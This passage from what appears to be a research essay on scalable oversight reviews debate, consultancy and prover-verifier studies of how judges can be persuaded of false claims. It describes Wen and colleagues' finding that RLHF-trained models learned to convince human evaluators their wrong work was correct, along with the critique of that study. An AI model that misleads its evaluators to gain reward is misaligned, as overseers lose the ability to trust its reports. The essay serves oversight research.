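Writing for a weak checker can also make a model less accurate. To avoid this, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the original solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to verify. The translations became easier to follow without a loss of accuracy, but nobody has yet measured the benefit with human readers.

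On the Riemann question, a translator could reduce the certificate to a few statements, each with a link, about what the theorem means, who vetted its wording, and which programs checked the proof. But the verifier in this method learns from solutions marked right or wrong. If those marks reflected the judge's misconceptions, the helpful prover would learn to write clear arguments for popular falsehoods. Surprising truths from an audit, each with outside evidence, would be useful training examples for correcting this.

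### How a judge can be talked into falsehoods

A judge that is open to argument may also accept a good argument for something false. In the consultancy sessions on COVID-19, 50.7% of people who started out right changed to the wrong answer when the consultant argued for it. When the consultant argued for the truth, 74.7% of those who started out wrong changed to the right answer.

In the example with a 2% prior, a judge swayed by arguments at these rates would accept about 134 of the 180 true claims and 497 of the 980 false ones. A judge that accepted only claims whose link led to a genuine certificate would accept 162 true claims and one false one.

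Better persuaders may make the problem worse. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true claims had a smaller advantage over false ones when language models did the persuading than when people did.

The best-known evidence that training can create this problem is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, with rewards that stood in for imperfect human approval. The models became better at convincing human evaluators that their work was correct, but no better at the tasks.

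Other researchers later inspected the code and found serious flaws. In the story task, the model that gave the rewards never saw the story, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. The policy saw a shortened story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran one version with a newer model, full stories and revised prompts, accuracy rose above 70% and the policy no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. Shortening the stories again greatly reduced accuracy but didn't bring that problem back, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the tests with people.

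Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate evaluators who don't have time to read them. The criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training, in which developers normally supply the relevant text. But an honesty judge without search does lack the text it needs to grade a report of recent news. The policy in the running example has an advantage over Wen's policy, because it has read the certificate and could learn to present real evidence if the judge could check it.

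### When argument favors the truth

Khan and colleagues tested how much checkable evidence matters. When they removed the quotations, judges became less accurate, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges who saw only quotations did better than those who saw both quotations and arguments. A policy reporting the Riemann proof may therefore do better to quote and link to the certificate than to argue at length that the judge should believe it.

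An opponent needs access to the same evidence as the policy so that it can expose what the policy leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in earlier consultancy experiments occurred because a human consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The opponent should also earn more reward for being right than for defeating the policy. Otherwise it has the same reason to exploit the judge's misconceptions as the critic had in the mathematics experiment.

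The judge also has to check what it reads. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, the judges worked through the problem themselves in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one unsuccessful pair, this rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, because the judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A developer can measure this before training by giving the judge both sound and faulty criticisms.

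People may not check an answer carefully even when they can search online. *Confirmation bias* (2025), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reports two experiments with GPT-4's answers. In one, people researched the answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

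A judge can check some surprising answers without an outside source. For the Monty Hall variant with a random host, the policy can write out the 300 games, and a judge that follows the count can reach the answer itself. Argument helps least with an obscure fact that the policy learned in training but can't trace to a document, because the judge then has only the policy's assertion to go on.
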